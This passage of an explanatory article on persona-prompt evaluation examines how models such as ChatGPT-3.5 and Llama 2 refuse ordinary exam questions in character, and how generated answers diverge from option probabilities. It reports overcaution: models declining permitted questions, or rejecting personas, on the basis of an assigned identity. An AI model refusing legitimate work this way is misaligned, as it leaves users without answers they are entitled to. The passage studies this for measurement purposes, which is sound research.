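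The opposite mistake is to miss a refusal that contains none of the usual words. When ChatGPT-3.5 was told to answer as an African person and asked about virtual memory, it replied that it wasn't familiar with the technical details and added, "My expertise lies in other areas, such as culture, history, and traditions." A search for "sorry" or "cannot" would not find this reply. It is an in-character refusal because the model gives no answer and bases its reason on the identity it was told to play.

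Sometimes the character is able to answer but unwilling. ChatGPT-3.5, playing a religious person, declined a question about scientific measurement because answering went against its religious beliefs. The reason still comes from the identity, so this also counts as an in-character refusal, though noting the difference may help later. A reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with this request" gives no reason, and the coder should mark it as unexplained instead of guessing. A reply that hits the token limit before giving an answer letter is not a refusal, and the evaluator should rerun it with a higher limit.

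Some replies give two reasons for refusing, such as being an AI and not wanting to offend. Coders can use any fixed rule for these, such as counting every reply that mentions sensitivity as a safety refusal, as long as they agree on it beforehand. Two people should code a few hundred replies separately and settle their disagreements before anyone counts the rest or gives them to an automatic classifier, which will also make mistakes.

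### What the counts can rule out

Refusals as a share of errors and refusals as a share of questions are different numbers, and studies report both. Let $A$ be the share of all questions the model gets right under the identity prompt, and $R$ the share it refuses without giving a letter. If refusals make up a fraction $f$ of its errors, then

$$R = f\,(1 - A)$$

The two shares also give a quick test of whether refusals could explain the whole fall from the baseline accuracy $A_0$. The most the model could have gained by answering is $R$, if it had got every refused question right. Refusals can be the full explanation only if

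$$A + R \geq A_0$$

Suppose a model scores 70% at baseline, and under the identity prompt it answers 45% of the questions correctly and refuses 15%. Counting every refusal as correct would raise its score only to 60%, so at least ten points of the drop must come from wrong answers. If the total had reached 70%, refusals could account for the whole drop, but this wouldn't prove that they did, because we don't know how many of the refused questions the model would have answered correctly.

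Accuracy on answered questions alone, $A/(1-R)$, can score each identity on a different set of questions. For example, a model playing a religious person may refuse physics questions but answer history questions, so its score covers different questions from the baseline's. Comparing two identities only on questions that neither refused avoids this.

### Refusals and wrong answers in ChatGPT-3.5

Gupta and colleagues made that comparison in the 2023 study that established in-character refusal as a problem. They tested 19 identities covering disability, religion, race, gender and politics on 24 datasets. Twenty-two of the datasets were MMLU subjects, and the other two tested reasoning about sport and writing short Python programs. They mostly used the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5.

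Accuracy fell significantly on at least one dataset for 80% of the identities. It fell most for the physically disabled and religious identities, each by more than 35% on average compared with "a human". These falls are relative, so a drop from 60% to 39% counts as 35%. As a religious person, the model lost 69% of its accuracy in college chemistry but only 11% in high-school world history. The largest fall for the physically disabled identity was 64%, in world history. The man, woman and Caucasian identities showed no significant overall drop.

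Refusals accounted for 58% of errors under the physically disabled identity, 49% under the religious one and 35% under the atheist one. For the political, racial and gender identities, the share was below 11%. The paper gives no rule for deciding what counted as a refusal, and a stricter or looser rule would change these figures.

Based on the published totals, refusals could explain the entire fall in accuracy for the physically disabled identity. With an illustrative baseline of 65%, a 35% relative fall leaves 42% of answers correct and 58% wrong. If 58% of those wrong answers are refusals, the model refused about 34% of all questions. It would have needed to answer about two-thirds of those correctly to get back to 65%, which is close to its normal rate.

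The comparison on shared questions is better evidence that refusals were not the only cause of the accuracy gaps. When Gupta and colleagues kept only the questions that neither identity had refused, the gap between the disabled and able-bodied identities shrank, as expected, but large gaps remained in other comparisons. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter's accuracy was 39% below the Obama supporter's, and refusals cannot explain this gap because the model had answered every question as both.

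The 39% figure is uncertain. The college mathematics set has 99 questions, so the gap could be as small as 20 right answers against 33. It is also an example chosen from 120 comparisons (five pairs of identities on 24 datasets), and this analysis used one wording and one run per identity. The evidence that refusals don't fully explain some gaps is stronger than the evidence for the size of this one.

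The same study tested three other models on a smaller scale, with 12 identities, one wording and a single run. All 12 identities scored significantly lower than "a human" on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, as did 10 of the 12 on Llama-2-70b-chat. On GPT-4-Turbo, five differed significantly from "a human", and the gaps were much smaller. The breakdown into refusals and other errors covers only the June version of ChatGPT-3.5, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4-Turbo improved by refusing less or by answering better.

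### Telling the model not to refuse

If refusals cause much of the fall, an instruction not to refuse should help. Gupta and colleagues added several instructions to the identity prompt and measured how far the physically disabled identity still fell below the able-bodied one on four MMLU subjects:

| Change to the prompt | World history | Law | College mathematics | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
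| None | 70.6% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 26.1% |
| "Don't refuse to answer the question" | 65.2% | 49.6% | 33.7% | 41.7% |
| A longer ban on refusing | 41.9% | 32.3% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| A matching profession | 2.5% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 12.0% |

The short instruction hardly helped, and the gap grew in law and physics. The longer version, which told the model to exert itself and included the words "Refusing to provide an answer is not acceptable", narrowed the gap in all four subjects, and by about two-thirds in mathematics. It did less for the religious identity, whose average gap with the atheist identity across four science and computing subjects fell from 53% to 46%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such instructions have little or no effect, which is a little too strong for the longer version.

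Some prompts that encouraged the model to try harder widened the gap between identities. When told to make every effort "while staying within the scope of this role", the model scored 88.3% lower in college physics as a religious person than as an atheist, compared with 57.7% lower without that instruction. The prompt encourages effort, but its mention of the role's scope also points the model back to the limits it has assumed for the character.

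The last row of the table comes from changing the identity, for example from "a physically-disabled person" to "a physically-disabled historian". Both sides of the comparison gained the profession, so the added expertise alone doesn't explain why the gap nearly closed. The prompt still mentioned the disability, yet the model could evidently answer, which counts against the idea that those words simply disrupt its computation. The result fits refusal and role-play better, since a historian has no reason to decline a history question or get it wrong. A "physically-disabled religious" person also scored higher than either identity did alone, which would be odd if each phrase lowered the score independently.

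These are still inferences from changes to the prompt. Gupta and colleagues collected only generated answers, not option probabilities, so they have no record of which letter the model favoured on each question it refused. When the model answers wrongly, its written working can show where the error is, but not whether role-play or capability loss caused it. Banning refusals doesn't settle this, because the ban becomes part of the prompt and may change how the model plays the character.

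### Refusal rates in newer models

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the largest later study of refusals, used different tasks. It tested 16 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 15 identities. One task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the second task the model judged whether a text was polite, and in the third whether a text was offensive. Each model received about 127,000 prompts, sampled from combinations of text, identity and nine prompt wordings.

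Average refusal rates were 1.37% for inference, 5.64% for politeness and 14.68% for offensiveness. Two old models account for many of these refusals. Llama-2-13B refused 87.36% of the offensiveness prompts and Llama-2-7B refused 76.54%, while Llama-3.2-3B refused 0.10% and Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Without the two Llama 2 models, the average falls to about 5% for offensiveness and about 0.03% for inference. The later models almost never refused inference prompts, and inference is the task most like an exam.

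Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the identity matters less as models become more capable, and that earlier work probably overestimated its effect. In their analysis, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the identity and the prompt wording. A baseline is needed here too, because Llama-2-13B refused about 75% of the offensiveness prompts even with no identity. Gemma is an exception to the trend. The original 7B model refused 0.19% of the offensiveness prompts, but its successor, Gemma-2-9B, refused 13.18%, though it almost never refused without an identity.

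Part of that exception may come from the counting. The prompts asked questions such as whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive, without telling the model to play an identity. A program then counted any reply that began with "no," as a refusal, along with openings like "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". "No, a Black person would not find this offensive" is an answer, but the program would record it as a refusal. When the prompt left the form of the reply open, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate was 39.65% and Qwen1.5-32B's was 51.98%. Those prompts made up a third of the total, which means that nearly all of both models' refusals came from them rather than from prompts that asked for only a label. Miscounted answers would produce this pattern, but so could real refusals. The Llama 2 models, however, refused more often when asked for only a label.

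These refusals also affected different identities from those in the 2023 study. Refusal rates were highest for Black people (14.67%) and white people (12.34%), and lowest for able-bodied people (4.24%). ChatGPT-3.5 had rarely refused for racial identities but had often refused for disability and religion. This is probably because a model tends to refuse on safety grounds when asked to judge offensiveness on behalf of a racial group, but to claim incompetence when asked an exam question. A combined refusal rate would hide this difference, and a fall in one kind of refusal is weak evidence of a change in the other.

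### Refusing to take on the identity

A model may also refuse because of the identity rather than the question. In 2024 Luz de Araujo and Roth found that GPT-4 often did this with political figures. On questionnaires about social attitudes, it refused 22.82% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% of the time as the Austrian far-right politician Jörg Haider. Its stated reason, that it couldn't respond as a real person, applies equally to both.

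Refusals of this kind still occurred in 2026. *The Chameleon's Limit* reports safety refusals over intellectual disability, and also a case in which HER-32B, a model trained for role-play, rejected an accountant's profile as contradictory. Its stated reasons were that the accountant had no education and that someone so neurotic and disagreeable might not suit "a stable accounting career". The objection about education is reasonable, but the one about personality is a stereotype, and the researchers had deliberately kept such unusual but realistic people in their set. This refusal counts as dropping the role under the coding scheme, because the model treated the identity as implausible rather than sensitive.

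The paper quotes these refusals but doesn't report how often they occurred. The researchers had asked for self-introductions, which focus on the identity, so exam questions may provoke fewer refusals. Refusals also depend heavily on the model. In the abortion survey in *Behavioral Coherence*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes replied "I cannot create content that promotes or condones abortion", although its task was only to choose options from a list. None of the other models in that study refused for any of the 627 people.

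### Is in-character refusal still common?

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2023 exam on newer models, and it found almost no effect. The study gave 1,800 MMLU questions in 18 subjects to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. It assigned identities based on sex, ethnicity and migrant status, in the form "You are a migrant". Of 720 comparisons between pairs of identities, five were statistically significant, and two remained so after correcting for the number of tests.

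That is reassuring about sex and ethnicity, though ChatGPT-3.5 had rarely refused when given those identities. But Sorokovikova and colleagues included no disabled or religious identities, which had produced most of the refusals. They also told the model to give only the letter of the correct answer, which discourages it from explaining why its character can't reply, and they didn't ask it to mirror the persona's abilities. With 100 questions per subject, the test could also miss modest differences. It shows that an identity label alone no longer has much effect on single-letter answers, but it doesn't show what happens when the model can write freely.

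Identity prompts still lower scores where refusal is an unlikely cause. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that every version of an expert identity reduced accuracy on MMLU, and that the shortest version reduced it least. An expert has no reason to say they don't know the answer or to pretend not to know it, so capability loss is a more plausible explanation for these drops. It may also contribute when the identity is a religious or disabled person.

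In-character refusal is probably now rare on ordinary exam questions. Newer models refused almost none of the inference prompts, and the 2026 study of text ratings described earlier found refusal rates of at most 4.01%. But neither study told a model to answer exam questions as a disabled or religious person and keep strictly to that identity, so the conditions that produced the original refusals have largely not been tested on current models.

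An evaluator with a 2026 model can test for refusals directly with the 2023 wordings, the two worst-affected identities and a prompt that lets the model explain itself. Detecting rare refusals takes many replies. If $n$ independent replies contain no refusals, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). This limit is about 3% for 100 replies without a refusal, and about 0.3% for 1,000.

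## How often the two readings disagree

Once the replies have been coded, the mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the reply differs from the option-probability answer, refusals included. On exam questions it ranged from 9% to 57% for models released in 2023 and early 2024. It is probably far lower for current models when the prompt asks for a bare letter or number, but there seems to be no published measurement on exam questions with an identity prompt.

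### Six models from 2023

The standard comparison is *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which tested six instruction-tuned models without identity prompts: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Newer models have since replaced all six.

The main test used 414 opinion questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. It always wrote its most probable next token, so its replies involved no random sampling. The options included "Refused", so a written refusal counted as a mismatch only if the most probable letter belonged to another option.

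Wang and colleagues used four instructions. All of them asked the model to select one of the listed options, and three added something:

| Instruction | Addition |
|---|---|
| Low | none |
| Medium | "only give a single letter" |
| High | "start your answer with a single letter" |
| Example | a dummy question followed by "Answer: C" |

The mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell as the models got larger, from 66.2% with 7 billion parameters to 13.3% with 70 billion. The Mistral models generally had lower rates than Llama 2. The rate was lower with the high instruction than with the low one for every model except the newer Mistral-7B, but some disagreement remained even with the high instruction.

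Refusals caused only some of the mismatches. Llama-2-7B refused 51.4% of the opinion questions, the highest rate of the six models, while the 70B model refused fewer than 10%. In a considerable share of the mismatches, the model answered the question but gave one option in its written reply and assigned a higher first-token probability to another.

Five of the six models had a higher mismatch rate with the worked example than with the high instruction. When the example was "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the high instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both readings moved towards A and B. An evaluator who adds an example to get tidier replies can therefore push the option probabilities towards the example's letter. Using several examples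 with different letters should reduce the problem, though Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

Sampling settings matter as well. Raising the temperature lowered both the refusal rate and the mismatch rate, but made the answers less consistent.

### Errors in reading the replies

Some apparent mismatches are mistakes by the program that reads the replies. To measure this, Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand, 414 from each of five models, and tested several automatic methods on a fifth of them:

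| Method | Replies read correctly |
|---|---|
| Searching the text for an option letter | 55% |
| Asking Mistral-7B, with no examples | 35% |
| Asking Mistral-7B, with four examples | 72% |
| Mistral-7B trained on 80 labelled replies | about 97% |
| Mistral-7B trained on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

The letter search was least accurate on Llama-2-7B, the model for which it was most needed. It read only 25.3% of that model's replies correctly, compared with 72.3% of Llama-2-13B's. Each misread reply can create or hide a mismatch, so a method that is 99% accurate can change the mismatch rate by at most one percentage point. A method that is right a quarter of the time could change it by up to 75 points, which would make the result meaningless.

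Eighty labelled replies were enough to get most of the improvement. A current model would probably need fewer examples than Mistral-7B did. Evaluators should still check the readings against a hand-labelled sample and publish the accuracy for each model.

A classifier that works on one set of replies may also do worse on another. In *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on MMLU replies from Llama 2 and Mistral. The best ones were at least 99% accurate on replies from Gemma-7B, which were not in their training data, although Gemma's very regular style made that easier. Classifiers trained on replies to opinion questions mostly lost one to four points of accuracy on MMLU replies, but their accuracy fell to about 88% on Llama 2's replies to questions with extra options such as "Refuse" and "I do not know". Identity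 prompts encourage these kinds of reply, so the hand-labelled sample should include replies in character.

### Similar scores can hide a high mismatch rate

On MMLU, Wang and colleagues used the medium instruction and gave no worked examples. The table shows their results, with Gemma-7B added from *Look at the Text*:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy of generated answers | Accuracy of option-probability answers |
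|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

In these tests, the generated answers scored higher than the option probabilities for all seven models, even though evaluators often use option probabilities to look for ability that the text doesn't show. The gap was under two points for the four models with the lowest mismatch rates and more than 20 points for Gemma-7B.

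The mismatch rate is much larger than the gap in accuracy because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the generated answer gets right, $c$ the share that only the option-probability answer gets right, and $e$ the share on which both are wrong but differ. Then

$$\text{accuracy gap} = b - c, \qquad \text{mismatch rate} = b + c + e$$

For Llama-2-7B, $b - c$ is 6.1 points and $b + c + e$ is 51.4 points. Many combinations fit those totals, such as $b = 20$, $c = 13.9$ and $e = 17.5$. The value of $c$ could be anywhere from zero, which would mean the option probabilities never gave a right answer where the text didn't, to 22.6. The two accuracy figures don't determine $c$, so anyone looking for ability that the text doesn't show needs to publish $b$ and $c$ separately.

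Large differences between the two readings can cancel out in an overall score, as the MMLU subject "Moral scenarios" shows. It asks whether the characters in short stories have done something clearly wrong. Llama-2-7B refused all 895 questions in text and scored zero. The option-probability reading always produces a letter, so it had a chance of being right on each question. Option probabilities understated this model's ability on the exam as a whole, but on this subject they produced answers that no user would have received.

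The 895 "moral scenarios" questions make up 6.4% of MMLU's 14,042 test questions. A rough calculation can exclude them by assuming that the published scores are averages over all questions and that the option-probability answers to this subject were right a quarter of the time, as guesses would be. Without the subject, the generated answers would score about 43.8% and the option-probability answers about 35.6%, widening the gap from 6 points to about 8. In-character refusals also cluster in certain subjects, as they did when ChatGPT-3.5 played a religious person, so evaluators should report both readings by subject as well as overall.

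### What Llama-2-7B's mismatches consisted of

*Look at the Text* also gives enough detail to estimate how many of the mismatches were refusals. Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 800 of Llama-2-7B's replies to MMLU questions with the ordinary four options. They found that 99 (12%) were refusals and 16 (2%) contradicted themselves, for example by choosing A and then describing option B. MMLU has no "Refused" option, so every refusal is a mismatch. If the 800 replies are typical, refusals account for about 12 of the 51.4 percentage points of mismatch. In most of the remaining mismatches, the model must have written a different letter from the one of the four with the highest first-token probability.

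Formatting explains some of those differences. Llama 2 began its replies with a token that was only a space, and Gemma-7B usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving a letter, so the option letters had little probability at the first token. When Wang and colleagues read Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third instead, the option-probability answers became slightly more stable, but were still less stable than the text answers.

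Mistral-7B v0.2, by contrast, never refused in its 800 labelled replies, but it said in 20 that no option was correct and contradicted itself in 37. Those 57 replies are 7% of the sample, a lot for a model with a mismatch rate of only 10.2%. However, Wang and colleagues left self-contradictory replies out of their analysis, so it isn't possible to say how many of Mistral's mismatches those replies would explain.

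The two papers also differ on the accuracy of Llama-2-7B's generated answers, which is 41.0% in *My Answer is C* and 43.1% in *Look at the Text*. Both give 34.9% for the option-probability score, so the difference must come from the replies or from how the researchers read them. It is about a third of the gap that *My Answer is C* found between the two readings.

### Which answer changes when the question is reworded

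When two readings disagree, it helps to know which one is more stable. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues altered MMLU questions in ways that shouldn't change the answer. They added typing errors, swapped words in the question, or reordered the options. They then measured how much each reading varied, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i P(A_i) \log_2 P(A_i)$$

Here $P(A_i)$ is the share of runs that gave answer $A_i$, and lower entropy means a more stable answer. With four runs, the entropy is 0 if all give the same answer, 0.81 if three agree and one differs, and 2 if all four differ.

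| Model | Words swapped: option probabilities | Words swapped: text | Options reordered: option probabilities | Options reordered: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Mistral had the lowest mismatch rate of the four models, and its two readings were about equally stable. For the other three, the generated answers were clearly more stable. Reordering the options had the largest effect on both readings, partly because models tend to favour particular letters. A correction called PriDe estimates that preference and removes it from the probabilities. Even after this correction, the option-probability answers of Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B were more biased towards particular letters than their generated answers.

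Wang and colleagues also added three options to each question: "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I do not know". Among the Llama 2 and Gemma models, this changed the option-probability answer on up to nearly 70% of questions, and the generated answer much less often. The option-probability answers that moved to the new options were spread fairly evenly among them, which suggests that chance played a large part, but Llama-2-7B's written refusals mostly stayed refusals. Adding a refusal option may therefore be a poor way to measure how often a model would refuse.

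Generated answers can be stable without being accurate. On "moral scenarios", Llama-2-7B's generated answers showed no bias towards any letter because it refused every question. A model that always declines science questions when told to play a religious person would look just as stable. These results favour generated answers as a record of what a model does, but a stable refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

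### Simulated survey respondents

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the two readings in which the prompt describes a person. They produced 32 million simulated answers with ten open-weight models and eight methods, and compared them with real people's answers in four surveys. Three surveys asked how people had voted, in the US in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025. The fourth asked Americans about social and cultural change.

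Three of the methods used token probabilities and three restricted the format of the written output. In the other two, the model replied freely and then classified its own reply.

Ahnert and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well each method predicted individual answers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and here weights every option equally. Classifying free replies scored higher than first-token probabilities in all four surveys, by 0.127, 0.215, 0.184 and 0.037. An answer prefix changed the score by only 0.013, 0.069, 0.059 and −0.021. It improved the score significantly in only one survey, the German one from 2017, and significantly worsened it in the survey on social change.

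Part of the difference comes from missing answers. Ahnert and colleagues marked output as wrong if it contained none of the options, and the token-probability methods produced more such output, especially with reasoning models. The scores therefore don't show how much worse these methods were when they did produce an answer.

The token-probability methods were also less stable. Each question appeared in four formats, with or without option letters and with the options in normal or reversed order. Fleiss's kappa measures how well answers agree across the formats. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

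| Method | Models with 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Restricted vocabulary | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Written output limited to one option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free reply, then classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Ahnert and colleagues didn't report how often the two readings disagreed, but these figures imply that the rate was substantial. Larger models gave much more stable written replies, but their first-token answers were no more stable than those of the smallest models. If a large model's replies are mostly classified the same way across the four formats while its first-token answers often change, the two readings can't agree in every format.

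Token probabilities did better at matching the distribution of answers in a group, such as women or residents of one state. In the US vote survey, no method was significantly better than first-token probabilities, and classifying free replies was significantly worse. In the two German surveys, the free replies matched the groups much better. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against token-probability methods for simulated surveys, and most of their results support that, but the US vote survey is an exception.

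A more important limit for anyone studying identity prompts is that the system prompt told the model it was a political scientist predicting responses. The respondent's description followed in the first person, with sentences such as "I am from [state]." The model's assigned identity was therefore the expert, and a political scientist has no reason to decline to predict a vote. The study shows that option probabilities can be unreliable when a prompt describes a person, but not how often a model playing that person would refuse, or what its option probabilities would be if it did.

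### When whole distributions agree

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found close agreement between the two readings in the one model they checked. They asked models to answer as the person described in prompts such as "You are a Hispanic woman", and took their main survey results from option probabilities. To check these results, they had OLMo-2-7B answer each question 100 times in free text and compared the shares of its chosen options with the probabilities. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.034, with a spread of 0.025.

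The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It suits survey questions because the options usually have an order. Confusing "very worried" with "somewhat worried" is a smaller error than confusing it with "not worried at all". For $K$ options in order, on a scale where the two ends are 1 apart, the distance is

$$W = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F(k) - G(k)|$$

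$F(k)$ and $G(k)$ are the total probabilities that the two distributions give to the first $k$ options. With five options, moving 10% of the probability by one option gives a distance of 0.025, and moving it from the first option to the last gives 0.1. A distance of 0.034 is the same as moving about 14% of the probability by one option. For comparison, Lutz and colleagues found a distance of about 0.25 between random answers and real people's answers.

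This is good evidence that OLMo-2-7B's option probabilities predicted its written answers to these questions. But it comes from only one model, which Lutz and colleagues chose because it matched people's opinions best. That model also seldom abandoned its role. When asked for self-descriptions, it refused or answered as an AI in at most 2.4% of replies for any group and prompt type. Gemma-3-27B did so in up to 100% of replies for some combinations, particularly when the prompt was written as an interview and the person was nonbinary. The two readings might agree much less for a model like Gemma-3-27B.

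A small distance between distributions also doesn't guarantee a low mismatch rate. If the option probabilities are 51% for "agree" and 49% for "disagree", and 100 replies split 49 to 51, the distributions are almost identical but the most common answer is different. A single sampled reply can produce a mismatch even when the probabilities are exactly right. If the model gives B a probability of 0.6 and samples one answer, it will choose something other than B 40% of the time.

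This second effect can inflate the mismatch rate in any study that samples only once. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, compared GPT-4o's first generated token with its most probable option label at a temperature of 1. At that setting, some mismatches are due to sampling alone. To compare single answers, an evaluator can generate the most probable token each time, as Wang and colleagues did, or take the most common answer from many samples.

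In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) took both readings from models playing a wider range of characters. They gave models 100 personas and asked them to answer 30 questions from a psychological questionnaire about morality, starting each answer with a rating from 0 to 5 and then explaining it. For five OpenAI models, they used next-token probabilities to calculate how much the ratings varied between personas and how much they varied when the same persona answered again. For the smallest models, they also sampled 50 ratings for each persona and question at three temperatures, and the results agreed well with the calculated ones.

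The design made agreement likely. When a model starts with a number, there is no opening sentence to make the two readings differ, and overall measures of variation can match even when individual ratings differ. Costa and colleagues dropped a persona from a model's results if it still lacked a valid rating for even one question after repeated attempts. This made sense for their purpose, but it means that the comparison doesn't cover refusals.

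### Why the results differ, and what has changed

Differences in reply format explain much of the conflict between these studies. The two readings agree when the model begins its reply with the option itself, but they can differ widely otherwise. OLMo-2-7B and the OpenAI models seem to have begun with the option nearly every time, while Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B usually did not, even when instructed to give a single letter. Larger models followed the instruction better, and stricter instructions usually helped. The rest of the conflict comes from whether the studies compared single answers or distributions, since single answers can differ on questions where the distributions are almost the same.

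Current models appear to follow such instructions very closely. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents that used models such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, reports that the answer digits had an average option mass of 99.7%. The remaining 0.3% limits how often the two readings could differ at the first token. On a question with five options, the most probable token must be an option whenever all other tokens together have less than one-sixth of the probability. Because those tokens average only 0.3%, they can reach one-sixth on at most 1.8% of readings. On the other 98%, a reply that continued from the same point with the most probable token would begin with the option-probability answer.

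The model could still contradict that digit later in its reply, and the figure applies to a prompt that asks for digits. Kim and No found that a current model can prefer one opening token just as strongly in free text. If that token begins a sentence, the two readings can disagree.

Refusals have also become rare on ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, collected 400 free-text replies in each language from four models without an identity prompt. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini refused 0.03% and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Swahili and Zulu, and no model refused a question in English. Refusals at these rates would add less than half a percentage point to a mismatch rate.

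Researchers still treat the mismatch as a problem. *Probable but Not Valid*, an October 2026 paper on simulated survey respondents, repeats the warning that first-token probabilities often don't match the text the model generates. It adds that log-probabilities, sampled answers and percentages written by the model match human answers to different degrees. The warning is reasonable for free-text replies, but the 2024 mismatch rates are weak evidence about a 2026 model that begins its answer with a letter or number.

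No 2026 study seems to have used both readings on exam questions while a model played an identity. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* found that accuracy on MMLU fell under expert identities, but it scored the answers by the log-probabilities of the four letters and has no matching figure for generated answers. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, used only generated answers, and their questions came from a survey of values.

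The mismatch rate for a current model playing a religious or disabled person in an exam is unknown. It is likely to be a few per cent at most if the prompt tells the model to reply with one letter, because the model has little room to say anything else. It could be much higher if the prompt lets the model explain itself, since even a model that always chooses the same answer may begin its reply with a sentence instead of the letter. The evaluator should run both versions, because a low rate in the single-letter version doesn't show that the readings would agree in ordinary use.

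### How to report disagreement

A mismatch rate is easier to interpret when it is split into three parts:

$$\text{mismatch rate} = \text{refusal} + \text{different option} + \text{unreadable reply}$$

Refusals, different options and unreadable replies are each given as a share of all questions, including those on which the two readings agree. Refusals include in-character refusals, safety refusals and replies in which the model drops the role without answering. The evaluator can list these separately. A different option means the reply clearly chooses one answer while the option probabilities favour another. In an unreadable reply, the model picks two options, contradicts itself, runs out of tokens or never gets to an answer.

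Unreadable replies need their own category because many studies drop them. Taday Morocho and colleagues limited replies to 40 tokens and used a program to match each one to an option. They obtained valid answers for 2,345 of 2,596 simulated people with Llama-2-13B and for 2,359 with Qwen3-4B, so about 9% to 10% of the people are missing from each set of results. Such a program would reject both a long in-character refusal and a reply cut short by the limit, but reading a sample of the rejected replies would show which kind they were.

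Here is an invented report for one model that answers 500 questions:

| Result | No identity | Religious person |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings give the same option | 94.0% | 71.0% |
| Refusal | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Different option | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| Unreadable reply | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| **Mismatch rate** | **6.0%** | **29.0%** |

The identity prompt raises the mismatch rate by 23 points, and refusals account for 17.6 of them. Forced choice would fill in an answer to the 18% of questions that the model refused, and would replace the model's answer with a different one on another 9%. Any change in the score could come from either group, so the report should include the number of correct option-probability answers in each.

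The baseline column is essential because some disagreement has nothing to do with the identity. In this example, the two readings give different answers on 4.6% of questions without an identity, so only about half of the 9% is new. Two letters chosen independently and at random from four options would differ 75% of the time, which sets a rough upper limit. A rate near that level suggests that the option probabilities have almost no connection with what the model writes, and the evaluator should check the token position and the spelling of the option letters before attributing the disagreement to the identity.

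The evaluator should also report the exact instruction, any answer prefix, the temperature, the number of samples per question, the option mass and the accuracy of the program used to classify the replies. If the exam includes a "Refused" option, the evaluator should say whether two refusals count as agreement. Wang and colleagues counted two refusals as agreement on opinion questions, but MMLU has no "Refused" option, so every written refusal there was a mismatch. A model that refuses equally often on both could therefore have a higher mismatch rate on MMLU than on the opinion questions.

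## Whether the assigned identity still affects option probabilities

Forced choice removes refusals, but the identity prompt can still raise or lower the probability of each option, because a line such as "You are a religious person" is in the context when the model computes the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

The probability of a letter is the product of two factors:

$$P(\ell \mid c) = M(c) \times P_{\text{opt}}(\ell \mid c)$$

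A letter's probability is the option mass, which is the total probability of all four letters, multiplied by that letter's share of it. Forced choice depends only on the shares. If an identity prompt only makes the model more likely to refuse, it lowers the probabilities of all four letters in proportion, and the same letter still has the highest. If the prompt changes what the model would answer, the shares change too.

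In this invented example, the correct answer is B:

| Option | No identity | Identity: refusal only | Identity: refusal and role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| **Option mass** | **0.98** | **0.098** | **0.098** |
| **Forced choice** | **B** | **B** | **C** |

A fall in option mass suggests that the model has become less likely to answer directly. It does not show which answer is now most likely, since the last two columns have the same option mass but different answers.

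Simulated surveys are useful only if option probabilities differ between personas. On an exam, the same option is right whoever is answering, so it is less obvious that an identity should affect the probabilities.

### Experts and outsiders

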